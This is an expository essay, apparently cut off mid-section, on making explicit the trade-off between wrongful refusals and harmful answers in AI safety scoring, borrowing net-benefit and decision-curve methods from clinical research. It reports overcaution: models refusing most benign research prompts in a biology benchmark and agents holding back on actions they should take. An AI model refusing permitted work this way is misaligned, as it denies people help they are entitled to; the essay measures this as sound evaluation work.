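# Explicit Harm-to-Benefit Exchange Rates in AI Safety and Helpfulness Metrics

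## Two ways for a safety decision to go wrong

In the evaluation of AI safety, an exchange rate is the number of wrongful refusals that someone accepts to prevent one harmful answer. The idea applies to any AI system that has to decide whether to do what a person asks. Chatbots and other assistants that run on large language models receive mostly innocent requests and a few dangerous ones, and developers train the models to refuse the dangerous ones. A trained model can still help someone do harm, and it can also refuse someone who meant none. Researchers measure both failures and often combine them into a single score. Any such score contains an exchange rate, whether or not anybody chose it, and usually nobody states it. Clinical researchers have the same problem with tests that lead to treatment, and they have a method for stating the rate explicitly.

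### One question from a thousand people

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, describes a case where 1,000 different people ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of them are curious or want to avoid an accident while cleaning, but a few may want to hurt someone. Their messages are identical, so the system cannot tell the two groups apart and has to treat every sender the same way. Each exchange has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the sender means harm and whether the system answers.

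| | The sender means no harm | The sender means harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The system answers** | Correct answer | Harmful compliance (a miss) |
| **The system refuses** | Over-refusal (a false alarm) | Correct refusal |

Anthropic thinks Claude should probably answer this question, since the information is easy to find, useful to know, and not much help to a poisoner. It wants Claude to be more hesitant when someone asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

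A judgment like this implies an exchange rate, λ, which is the number of wrongful refusals that whoever makes it would accept to prevent one harmful answer. If 3 of the 1,000 senders mean harm, a policy of refusal turns away 997 innocent people to stop 3 others, so it is justified only if λ is more than 332.

The same calculation applies to Anthropic's more extreme cases. Anthropic says some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to cause harm. Declining makes sense only if λ is at least 999 in the first case and 999,999 in the second. Anthropic says other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. For those tasks, λ must be below 1. Anthropic doesn't state these rates itself, but the ones its examples imply span a factor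 of about a million. Its position that Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe also rules out an infinite rate as a general policy.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) takes a similar position with a milder example. A shopkeeper asks about popular shoplifting methods to look out for, and the recommended response lists them. A thief could use the same list, but OpenAI treats that as human misuse, which its usage policies address, and considers a refusal the worse response.

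Two rates describe a system's record over many requests. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the system answers, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A third rate, the base rate π, is the share of all requests that are harmful, and it describes the traffic rather than the system. Test sets usually label the text of a prompt as harmful, but in the household chemicals example the harm depends on the sender. A benchmark can therefore give a precise miss rate even when it includes prompts that would be harmful from some senders and harmless from others.

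### The model and the filter

A refusal can come from the language model itself, as a result of its training, or from a separate program, a filter or "guardrail", that inspects the request or the draft answer and blocks it. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the second arrangement. The model turns a prompt into an output, and the guardrail then passes that output to the user or suppresses it. Many guardrails compute a risk score and block whatever scores above a cut-off. The guardrail has its own miss rate (the probability that it accepts an output, given that the output is harmful) and its own false-alarm rate (the probability that it rejects an output, given that the output is safe). The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, but these definitions do not depend on which product performs best.

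Adding a blocking filter behind a model can lower misses and raise false alarms, but never the reverse. If the model answers 10% of harmful requests and the filter lets through 20% of those answers, only 2% of harmful requests succeed. If the model also refuses 4% of harmless requests and the filter blocks 5% of the remainder, the false-alarm rate rises from 4% to 8.8%. A score for the model alone may therefore describe the finished product poorly.

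Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for risky requests and send them to a less capable model. It also released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of users. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company at first deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign. A retrained classifier then cut the biology diversions by about 85%. Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, because both count correct blocks along with mistaken ones. The announcement also gives no miss rate for the old or new classifier, so readers cannot tell whether the change reduced safety, or by how much.

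### Ten thousand requests

Take a deployment that receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. The operator can choose between two systems with opposite habits.

| | Cautious system | Permissive system |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 3% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| Harmful answers, out of 100 harmful requests | 3 | 30 |
| Wrongful refusals, out of 9,900 harmless requests | 990 | 99 |

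The cautious system prevents 27 more harmful answers than the permissive one but wrongly refuses 891 more people, or 33 for each harmful answer prevented. An operator who would accept more than 33 wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful answer should choose the cautious system, and one who would accept fewer should choose the permissive system. If λ is 10, the weighted total of errors, counted in wrongful refusals, is 1,020 for the cautious system and 399 for the permissive one. If λ is 100, the totals are 1,290 and 3,099. The error rates are the same in both calculations, so further testing of the systems would not determine which one to choose.

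In general the break-even rate is

λ* = [(1 − π) / π] × [(difference in false-alarm rates) / (difference in miss rates)],

which here gives 99 × 0.09/0.27 = 33. The base rate does a lot of the work. If 10% of requests were harmful, the break-even rate would fall to 3, and if half were harmful, as is common in test sets, it would fall to one third. Plain accuracy, which counts every error as equally bad (λ = 1), therefore favours the cautious system on a balanced test set. In the deployment it favours the permissive one, with 129 errors against 993.

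Accuracy has this problem in real benchmarks too. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, know when to proceed with an action and when to hold back. Always proceeding scores 52.8%, even though it lets through every action the agent should have held. The models tested score higher, and they err mostly toward caution. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Whether this is too cautious depends on λ and on how common dangerous actions are in practice. The benchmark can't measure how common they are, because its cases are deliberately awkward.

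A refusal rate on its own is even less informative. The cautious system above refuses 1,087 requests, and 990 of those refusals are mistakes. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a panel of leading models on identical biology prompts and found outright refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three of the models refused more than half of the prompts in the benign tier, which consists of legitimate research requests, so a high refusal rate does not necessarily indicate prudence.

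### How far the two errors move together

One number would be enough to describe a system if every system that missed fewer harmful requests also refused more innocent people, in a fixed proportion. Research on whether this is so appears at first to conflict.

The older result suggests a tight link between rejecting toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and other models to screen out any that remained harmful. This produced about 80,000 safe prompts. The main comparison used about 1,000 hard ones, which at least three leading models had rejected, and 600 toxic prompts. Across 32 models from eight families, the rank correlation between the two rejection rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates put the models in the same order. For example,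 refusals of the hard safe prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7% between the first and last versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, but the last version rejected only 62% of the toxic prompts.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report almost no link between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it helps with harmful ones. They audited 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four benchmarks including OR-Bench. A second language model classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. On the OR-Bench prompts, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, where a perfect trade-off would give −1.

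That figure depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. Without it, the correlation across the published per-model rates is about −0.4. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of any single extreme case, is about −0.31 with Airavata included. With so few models, neither value is clearly different from zero, but the data also fit a weak trade-off, so "nearly uncorrelated" is too strong.

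The measurement is also noisy. Al Hasan and Biswas ran a second judge model over the same responses. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated closely (r = 0.990), but their harmful-compliance rates correlated much less (r = 0.356). On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's miss rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Errors of that size can hide a real relationship.

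Even so, −0.3 or −0.4 is far from OR-Bench's result, which is −0.89 when restated in terms of failures to reject toxic prompts instead of rejections. Differences in the models, prompts and measures can plausibly explain the gap.

- **Models.** The 2024 set included the main commercial systems of its day. If models are about equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and differ mostly in caution, their two error rates will trade off neatly. The audit covers open-weight models only, several of them small regional ones, and their skill varies a good deal. An unskilled model can be bad at both tasks.
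- **Prompts.** The 1,000 hard prompts are there because leading models refused them, which stretches the scale. Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of the hard set in 2024, and 11.12% of the much larger full set in the audit.
- **Measures.** Cui and colleagues counted any answer to a toxic prompt as a failure. In the audit a model could answer a toxic prompt harmlessly, for instance by correcting its premise, and still pass. Both of OR-Bench's measures record the same act, refusal, so a general readiness to refuse pushes them up together. The audit's miss rate also depends on what a model writes once it has decided to answer.

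So both findings can hold. Making a given model more cautious leads it to refuse more harmless prompts as well as more toxic ones. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be helpful as well as safe, all four of the models they tried refused more of both. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected around 35% more of the toxic prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, while Mistral-large rejected about 20% more of the toxic prompts and only 10% more of the harmless ones. Models also differ in how well they tell toxic prompts from harmless ones, and adjusting a model's caution does not improve that skill.

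The audit's figures show which choices need an exchange rate. If three of its models handled the deployment of 10,000 requests and their error rates carried over, Llama-3-8B would wrongly refuse about 1,101 people and give less than one harmful answer, while DeepSeek-R1-7B would refuse 26 and give 30 harmful answers. The break-even rate between these two is about 37 wrongful refusals per harmful answer. Qwen-2.5-7B would refuse 79 people and also give less than one harmful answer. It does better than Llama-3-8B on both counts, so no value of λ favours Llama-3-8B over it. Qwen-2.5-7B is also a better choice than DeepSeek-R1-7B for anyone who would accept two wrongful refusals to prevent one harmful answer. A better model can make the disagreement about λ much smaller, but it seldom removes it.

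Developers and researchers already make these choices, mostly without stating a number. Anthropic justified its broad biology filter by saying that misuse could be catastrophic, which implies a high exchange rate but doesn't specify it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the model's handling of harmful requests and its over-refusals separately, leaving readers to weigh them. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of requests about computer security, adds the rate of correct compliance to the rate of correct refusal, which gives them equal weight. How do current scores weight the two errors, and could their makers state those weights?

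## How clinicians put benefit and harm on one scale

A doctor often has to decide on treatment before knowing whether the patient has the disease. The four possible outcomes match those of a refusal decision, with treatment in place of refusal. Treating a patient is a true positive if they have the disease and a false positive if they don't. Leaving a patient untreated is a false negative if they have the disease and a true negative if they don't. Clinical researchers state how many false positives they would accept for one true positive, and use that number to score the tests and models that guide the decision.

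### From gains and losses to a threshold

Let B be what a sick patient gains from treatment, and H what a healthy patient loses by it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)H. It is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p/(1 − p) > H/B.

The gain and the loss are equal at the threshold probability,

p_t = H/(B + H) = 1/(1 + λ), where λ = B/H.

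Here too, λ is the exchange rate. A doctor who would treat nine healthy people in order to treat one sick person has a λ of 9 and a threshold of 1/10. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so the doctor doesn't have to put a figure on pain or years of life.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out this kind of reasoning in a 1975 cost-benefit analysis of treatment decisions. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one.

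The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a stroke or another serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack breaks even, because the drug removes one percentage point of risk and adds one. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. In the formula, B rises from 0.09 to 0.19 of a heart attack (0.10 or 0.20 prevented, less 0.01 for the side effect) and H stays at 0.01, so λ rises from 9 to 19.

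### Net benefit

Suppose that doctors treat everyone who tests positive. Among n patients there are TP true positives and FP false positives, so the test produces a total value of TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by n gives the average per patient, and dividing by B expresses that average in true positives:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t).

TP/n is the share of patients who are treated and need it, and FP/n is the share who are treated needlessly. The last factor equals H/B, or 1/λ, and converts false positives into an equivalent number of true positives. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out one useful one. Net benefit is measured in net true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to treating 7 sick patients in every 100 and no healthy ones.

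The literature uses the term "exchange rate" for different numbers. Vickers and two co-authors used it for the weight, 1/9, in a 2016 paper, and for the number of false positives worth one true positive in the 2019 guide. The 2019 usage matches λ.

False negatives and true negatives don't appear in the formula, but it does take them into account. As Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain, the benefit of a true positive is already a comparison with missing that patient, and the harm of a false positive is a comparison with leaving a healthy person alone. Rewriting the formula makes this visible. If π is the share of patients who are sick and FN is the number of sick patients missed, then

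net benefit = π − (λ × FN + FP)/(λn).

The expression λ × FN + FP is the same weighted error total used to choose between the cautious and permissive systems. For a given λ and group of patients, ranking tests by net benefit therefore gives the same order as ranking them by weighted errors. The highest possible net benefit is π, which a test reaches when it finds every sick patient and flags nobody else.

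### Three missed cancers for 25 biopsies

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) applies the formula to an invented study of 100 men with high levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. Men with high PSA are at higher risk of aggressive prostate cancer, but most have either no cancer or a low-grade tumour that needs no treatment. A biopsy can identify which men have aggressive cancer, but it is unpleasant and can cause an infection.

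Of the 100 men, 25 have high-grade cancer. Doctors currently biopsy all of them, which finds the 25 cancers but also leads to 75 unneeded biopsies. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, 22 of whom have high-grade cancer. Biopsying only those 72 would find 22 cancers, with 50 unneeded biopsies.

The marker spares 25 men a biopsy and misses three cancers. The break-even rate is therefore 25/3, or about 8.3 unneeded biopsies per cancer found, which corresponds to a threshold probability of cancer of 1/(1 + 8.3), or 10.7%. Doctors who would accept more unneeded biopsies than that to find one cancer should biopsy everyone, and those who would accept fewer should use the marker.

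| Threshold probability | λ | Net benefit, biopsy all | Net benefit, biopsy if marker is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.211 | 0.194 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 10.7% | 8.3 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.063 | 0.095 |

At the break-even point, the two policies have the same net benefit even though one finds three more cancers. Net benefit alone can't show that difference, so the counts are worth reporting too.

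Vickers and colleagues suppose that a urologist would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, accepting nine unneeded ones. This urologist should biopsy everyone, though the advantage is only about two net cancers per 1,000 men. They advise choosing the option with the higher net benefit almost regardless of the margin, as a wine merchant would choose the more profitable of two trades. That is sound if the figures are exact, but in a study of 100 men such a small lead could easily be due to chance.

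The margin does matter if the test itself is a burden. The researcher then asks how many patients a doctor would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one case, and subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the test's net benefit. For a magnetic resonance scan before a prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues suggest about 30, which gives a deduction of 0.033. At a threshold of 20%, the blood marker's margin over biopsying everyone is 0.0325. A blood test is much less burdensome than a scan, but if it were equally burdensome, the deduction would cancel the entire margin.

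### Decision curves and the default policies

Doctors disagree about λ, so one table row is not enough. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin wanted a way to compare prediction models that accounted for consequences but needed only the data used to test the models. In their method, a model that outputs a probability flags every patient whose predicted risk is at least the threshold p_t, and p_t also sets the weight on false positives. Plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds gives the decision curve. A yes-or-no test such as the blood marker flags the same men at every threshold, so only the weight changes along its curve.

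The plot also includes two default policies that need no test. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, because it produces neither true nor false positives. Treating everybody has a net benefit of

π − (1 − π) × p_t/(1 − p_t) = (π − p_t)/(1 − p_t),

which is positive when the threshold is below the base rate, zero when they are equal, and negative above it. In the biopsy example it reaches zero at 25%. A test is worth using only if it beats both defaults.

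Urologists routinely biopsy men with high PSA and don't biopsy men with low PSA, so a new test has to improve on biopsying everyone in the first group and no one in the second. Some well-known models fail this kind of comparison. When researchers tested two models of cardiovascular risk on British patients, the long-established Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used cut-off, which means doctors who followed it at that cut-off would have done no better than by treating nobody.

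On a decision curve, the best strategy at any threshold on the horizontal axis is the one with the highest line. Vickers and colleagues recommend thinking of the horizontal axis as preference and the vertical axis as benefit. People at the left are mainly worried about missing the disease, and people at the right are mainly worried about the biopsy. In the example, biopsying everyone is best up to a threshold of 10.7%, using the marker to decide is best from there to 30.6%, and biopsying no one is best above that.

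Where the default is to treat everyone, the result is often easier to understand as the number of interventions avoided. This is the difference in net benefit between using the test and treating everyone, multiplied by λ. At a threshold of 20%, the marker's difference of 0.0325 becomes 0.13, equivalent to sparing 13 men in every 100 an unneeded biopsy without missing any cancer. The marker actually spares 25 men an unneeded biopsy but misses three cancers, and each missed cancer counts as four biopsies, so 12 are subtracted from the 25.

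Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains the crossing points. Let s be the share of patients the test flags and r the share of flagged patients who are sick. The true positives are then sr of all patients and the false positives are s(1 − r), so

net benefit = s(r − p_t)/(1 − p_t).

This is above zero exactly when r is greater than p_t, so a test beats treating nobody if the disease rate among the patients it flags is above that threshold. By similar algebra, it beats treating everybody exactly when the disease rate among the patients it doesn't flag is below p_t.

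In the biopsy example, 22 of the 72 men with a high marker have high-grade cancer (30.6%), as do 3 of the 28 men with a low marker (10.7%). These two percentages are the crossing points. A doctor who would biopsy anyone with a risk above 8% would also biopsy the men with a low marker, because their risk is still 10.7%.

Hoessly adds that when doctors already use an established model, a new one should have to outperform it, a more relevant comparison than either default.

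### Disagreement about the threshold

The threshold is subjective, so researchers who choose λ might also be able to choose the winner. Vickers and colleagues reply that a study needs only a range of reasonable thresholds, and they show how a urologist might justify one for prostate biopsy. The urologist's own threshold is about 10%, and some colleagues might go down to 6% or 7%. The urologist reasons that nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, because that is roughly the rate of high-grade disease among all 70-year-olds, and doctors don't biopsy nearly every 70-year-old. The infection rate after a biopsy, around 4%, is another reason not to go lower. Some patients who are older or dislike medical procedures might want a threshold of 15%, but few would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. The range is therefore 5% to 20%, which corresponds to λ from 19 down to 4.

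Clinicians' disagreement about the threshold doesn't affect the choice of policy if one policy is best across the whole range. Van Calster and colleagues give a real example with an even wider range. Their example uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant before surgery, which can help doctors choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%, so some would accept 19 needless advanced operations per malignant tumour and others only 1.5. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX had a higher net benefit across the whole range than advanced surgery for everyone or for no one. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, it flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly. Of the 316 it didn't flag, 20 (6.3%) had a malignant tumour, which is below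 the threshold, as Hoessly's condition requires. ADNEX's net benefit at this threshold was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for advanced surgery for everyone.

The reply works less well for the blood marker, because its curve crosses the biopsy-all line at 10.7%, inside the reasonable range and very close to the urologist's threshold. Vickers and colleagues write that the usual conclusion in such cases is that the test is of unproven benefit, or that it is useful only for people with certain preferences. A hospital that wants one policy for all its patients still has to decide whose preferences to follow.

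Researchers have to choose the range of thresholds before they look at the curve, based on the harms of missing the disease and of treating people needlessly. Some have instead found that a model did best at thresholds between 30% and 40% and concluded that patients should use a threshold in that range, which Vickers and colleagues point out is backwards. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the range isn't based on those harms.

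Vickers and colleagues also argue that anyone who uses a prediction to make a decision needs a threshold. If a man's predicted risk of cancer is 40% and nobody can say whether that is high or low, the prediction can't help with the decision about a biopsy. This is a good answer to people who would rather not choose a threshold, but it doesn't show that a particular doctor's threshold is right, or that doctors will follow the threshold they state. An anxious doctor may order a biopsy despite a low predicted risk. Vickers and colleagues accept this, and suggest that studies of what doctors and patients do could supplement net benefit.

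### When the predicted risks are wrong

Another objection concerns calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A threshold of 10% has its intended meaning only if about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease. Suppose someone divides every prediction of a good prostate cancer model by 10. The model still ranks patients in the same order, but a man whose risk is 40% now gets a prediction of 4%, which is below the threshold, so he doesn't get a biopsy.

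Under Hoessly's two conditions, a model that overestimates risk can do worse than treating nobody, because it flags so many healthy people that the disease rate among flagged patients falls below the threshold. This is most likely when the threshold is above the base rate. A model that underestimates risk can do worse than treating everybody, mostly at thresholds below the base rate, because it leaves too many sick people unflagged. In one comparison of prostate cancer calculators, a model had a lower net benefit than biopsying all men at elevated risk because it underestimated their risk.

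When a model ranks patients well but its probabilities are badly scaled, a low net benefit is the right result, because doctors act on the predictions they get and patients bear the consequences until somebody corrects the fault. The correction is often easy, because recalibration only adjusts the probabilities, whereas better ranking usually requires better predictors or a new model. Millard (2025) suggests adding an "upper envelope" to the plot, a curve that shows how much net benefit a model could gain from recalibration alone. This distinguishes a poor model from a good one that needs recalibration.

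ADNEX needed such an adjustment because the women in the test had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. With λ at 9, the threshold probability was still 10%, since the value of the operation hadn't changed. But the cut-off that minimised the weighted sum of errors was a predicted risk of 6%, as one would expect when a model's predictions are too low.

Good calibration overall doesn't protect every group of patients. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026), an earlier version of the same paper, gives an example with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%. The model predicts a risk of 80% for half of the patients and 20% for the other half, and both figures are correct on average.

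| | Predicted risk | Number of patients | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

The model's expected net benefit is 0.30, while treating everybody and treating nobody both score zero. But the men it flags have a true risk of 40%, so among men it is worse than treating nobody. The women it doesn't flag have a true risk of 60%, so among women it is worse than treating everybody. Treating all the women and none of the men would have a net benefit of 0.34.

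### Why accuracy is a poor guide to action

Accuracy has been known to be a weak measure since 1884, when Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting programme. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that 96.6% of the 2,803 forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

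The philosopher C. S. Peirce responded the same year in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He proposed an index that subtracts the share of quiet periods with a false alarm from the share of tornadoes forecast. Finley scored 0.523 on it, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction. According to Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, dividing this average profit by the value of a true positive gives net benefit.

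Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and another 23 tornadoes came without a forecast. By the profit formula, his forecasts were better than never warning if a correct warning was worth more than 72/28, or about 2.6, false alarms. They were better than always warning if it was worth less than 2,680/23, or about 117. Under accuracy, a correct warning is worth only one false alarm, so never warning scores higher than Finley's forecasts.

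Clinical studies usually report sensitivity, the share of sick patients a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. For the blood marker these are 88% and 33%. A doctor can't decide whether to use the marker from these figures alone, because the decision also depends on the base rate and on λ. Setting a minimum standard, such as 90% sensitivity, doesn't solve the problem. It would rule out the marker even for a doctor with a threshold of 20%, for whom the marker is better than biopsying everyone. Peirce's index in effect adds sensitivity and specificity together, which treats them as equally important. Van Calster and colleagues note that choosing a cut-off to maximise this index implicitly assumes a threshold equal to the base rate. In the biopsy example that is 25%, which is higher than Vickers and colleagues think any doctor or patient would require.

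Another common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all the predictions by 10 leaves it unchanged. It is a good measure of how well a model separates the two groups, and Van Calster and colleagues defend it against critics who call it misleading for rare diseases. But they say that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

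Their review assesses 32 performance measures for two properties. A measure should be "proper", meaning that its expected value is best when the model's probabilities are correct. It should also have a clear focus, either purely statistical or on the value of decisions, and if it focuses on decisions, it must properly account for the harm from errors. Seventeen measures have both properties, fourteen have one, and only F1 has neither. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged patients who are sick, and does not directly account for true negatives.

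An example shows why the first property matters. Suppose a group of patients has a true risk of 30% and the threshold is 10%. A correct model flags them all and is 30% accurate. A model that wrongly puts their risk at 5% flags none of them and is 70% accurate. The correct model still has the higher net benefit, at 0.30 − 0.70/9 = 0.22 compared with zero.

The same effect appeared in real data when Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ADNEX model. Every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy and F1 got worse. A team choosing between the two versions by F1 would have kept the one with less reliable probabilities.

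Van Calster and colleagues recommend that studies report AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease. They also allow sensitivity and specificity as descriptive additions. Vickers, who co-invented decision curves, co-wrote the review, so its support for net benefit isn't independent. However, anyone can check the case against accuracy and F1 with a calculation like the one above.

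## The exchange rates inside common composite scores

The weight on false positives is the explicit exchange rate in net benefit. Other composite scores have an implicit rate, which anyone can calculate from the formula. It is how far one component must fall to cancel the effect of a small improvement in another. Economists use the same method to find how much of one good a buyer would give up for another.

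Let S be the share of harmful requests that a system refuses, and U the share of harmless requests that it answers. The calculation gives r, the number of points of U that one point of S is worth. Since λ counts requests and r counts percentage points, the conversion depends on how common each kind of request is. Among 10,000 requests of which 1% are harmful, a point of S is one request and a point of U is 99 requests, so if r is 1, λ is 99. In general,

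λ = r × (1 − π)/π.

Setting π to the test set's base rate gives the rate at which the score trades one test item for another. Setting it to a deployment's base rate gives the number of wrongful refusals that operators accept, usually without knowing it, when they choose a system by its score.

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all items that a system handles correctly, or πS + (1 − π)U. This makes r equal to π/(1 − π), so λ is 1 on the test set and the threshold probability is 50%. A system that maximises accuracy refuses only requests that are more likely to be harmful than harmless.

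*CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests small language models on malicious Chinese queries disguised with homophones, romanised spellings or invisible characters, and on borderline queries that only look dangerous. Its "composite error rate", which is one minus accuracy, is the number of unsafe answers plus wrongful refusals, divided by the number of queries. The benchmark has about 900 malicious queries and 250 borderline ones, so a point on the miss rate is about 9 queries and a point on the false-alarm rate is 2.5, which makes r about 3.6. The score trades one wrongful refusal for one unsafe answer only if the traffic has the same mix as the test. An operator who used it to choose a model for a deployment with 1% harmful requests would be accepting about 356 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer avoided.

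Balanced accuracy is the average of S and U, regardless of how many items each is based on. Its r is 1, its λ is (1 − π)/π, and its threshold probability is π. The same values apply to Peirce's index (S + U − 1), which is balanced accuracy on a different scale, and to *CyberDualEval*'s sum of two rates.

That threshold does not depend on how severe the harm is. If harmful requests become ten times rarer, the implied λ rises about tenfold, even though each harmful answer does as much damage as before.

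*SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging language models, has two safety scores with very different exchange rates. The main score is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses. It doesn't penalize over-refusal, so λ is infinite, and a model that refused everything would get full marks. An appendix adds 940 benign prompts to the 749 harmful ones and averages the refusal rate on harmful prompts with the compliance rate on benign ones to get a "balanced safety score". On those prompts λ is 940/749, or about 1.25. If the same score were computed on a deployment where 1% of requests are harmful, λ would be 99.

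Medical statisticians call Peirce's index Youden's J, and *RefusalBench* recommends it over the plain refusal rate for comparing models on biology prompts. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the panel but had a J close to zero, because it barely distinguished legitimate research from dangerous requests. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J. A higher J doesn't settle which model a laboratory should use, because J trades S and U point for point on every subject, and someone who fears an engineered pandemic may want a much higher exchange rate.

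### F1 and the system's own score

Developers of safety filters often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which they usually call recall. In counts,

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful items blocked, FP the number of harmless items blocked, and FN the number of harmful items let through.

Blocking one more harmful item turns a false negative into a true positive, which adds 2 to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. Each extra false alarm adds 1 to the bottom. If the filter catches one more harmful item at the price of λ false alarms, the top grows by 2 and the bottom by 1 + λ. The fraction stays the same if 2/(1 + λ) equals F1, so

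λ = 2/F1 − 1.

The lower a filter's F1, the more false alarms it can add for each additional harmful item it catches without lowering its score. The rate is about 1.2 false alarms per additional catch at an F1 of 0.9, 3 at 0.5, and 9 at 0.2.

The matching threshold probability, 1/(1 + λ), is F1/2. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) derived the same figure in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proving that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the best F1 it can achieve. They contrast this with ordinary cost-sensitive decisions, in which the cut-off depends only on the costs of the two errors. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the cut-off can't exceed 50% and λ can't fall below 1. F1 is therefore unsuitable for tasks like the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting, where a wrongful refusal may be the worse error.

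Lipton and colleagues point out two odd consequences. One is that the right decision about an item depends on the other items in the batch. An item with a 10% probability of being positive should be flagged if every other item is less likely to be positive. If all the others have a probability of 50%, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the cut-off is about 1/3, so the same item should not be flagged. A filter tuned this way could block a question in one test set and allow it in another, even if neither the question nor anyone's view of the risk has changed.

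The other concerns an uninformative classifier, which gives every item the same probability, the base rate. Flagging everything maximizes its F1. If 1% of requests are harmful, blocking everything has an F1 of about 0.02, which implies a λ of 100 and a threshold just below 1%. Every request has a probability of 1%, so the filter blocks them all. Anyone whose own λ is below 99 would do better with no filter.

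Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, object to this dependence on the system. They study programs that decide whether two database records refer to the same person, but the algebra applies to any classifier. F1 is also a weighted average of recall and precision, with a weight on recall of

(number of true positives that exist)/(number that exist + number flagged).

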